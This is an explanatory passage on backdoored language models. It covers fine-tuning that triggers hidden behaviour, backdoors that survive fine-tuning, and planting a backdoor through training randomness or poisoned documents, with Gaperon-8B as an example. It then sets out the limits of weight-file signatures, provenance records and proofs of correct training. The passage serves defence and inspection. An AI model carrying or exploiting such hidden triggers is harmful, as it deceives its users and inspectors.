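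Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and others in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Users also can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. An inspector should therefore test the version that will run, after its last modification, and repeat the tests after every update.

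### What a signature can prove

Knowing where a weight file came from helps when nobody can be certain what it does. A developer can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and sign it with a private key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A developer's signature on a model protects users against a stranger who edits the model and uploads it under the developer's name. It also gives inspectors a reliable original to compare with later versions. The developer can sign a record of the model's history too, listing its base model and each round of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues name two systems for such records, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate media.

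A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether it is safe. The makers of Gaperon-8B could sign it, and the signature would be valid despite the model's backdoor. An employee could alter the weights before the company signs them, or a thief could steal the signing key. Somebody could also change the file after the user has checked it, so the software should check it again each time it loads the weights. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so they have to trust the provider to run the version it signed.

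A stronger guarantee would cover the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a company could prove that it carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their strongest backdoors can be planted by tampering with those alone. Producing it would take considerably more work than the training. It would also not rule out poisoned documents in the agreed data, so Gaperon-8B, which was trained on such documents, could still have a valid proof that every step was correct.
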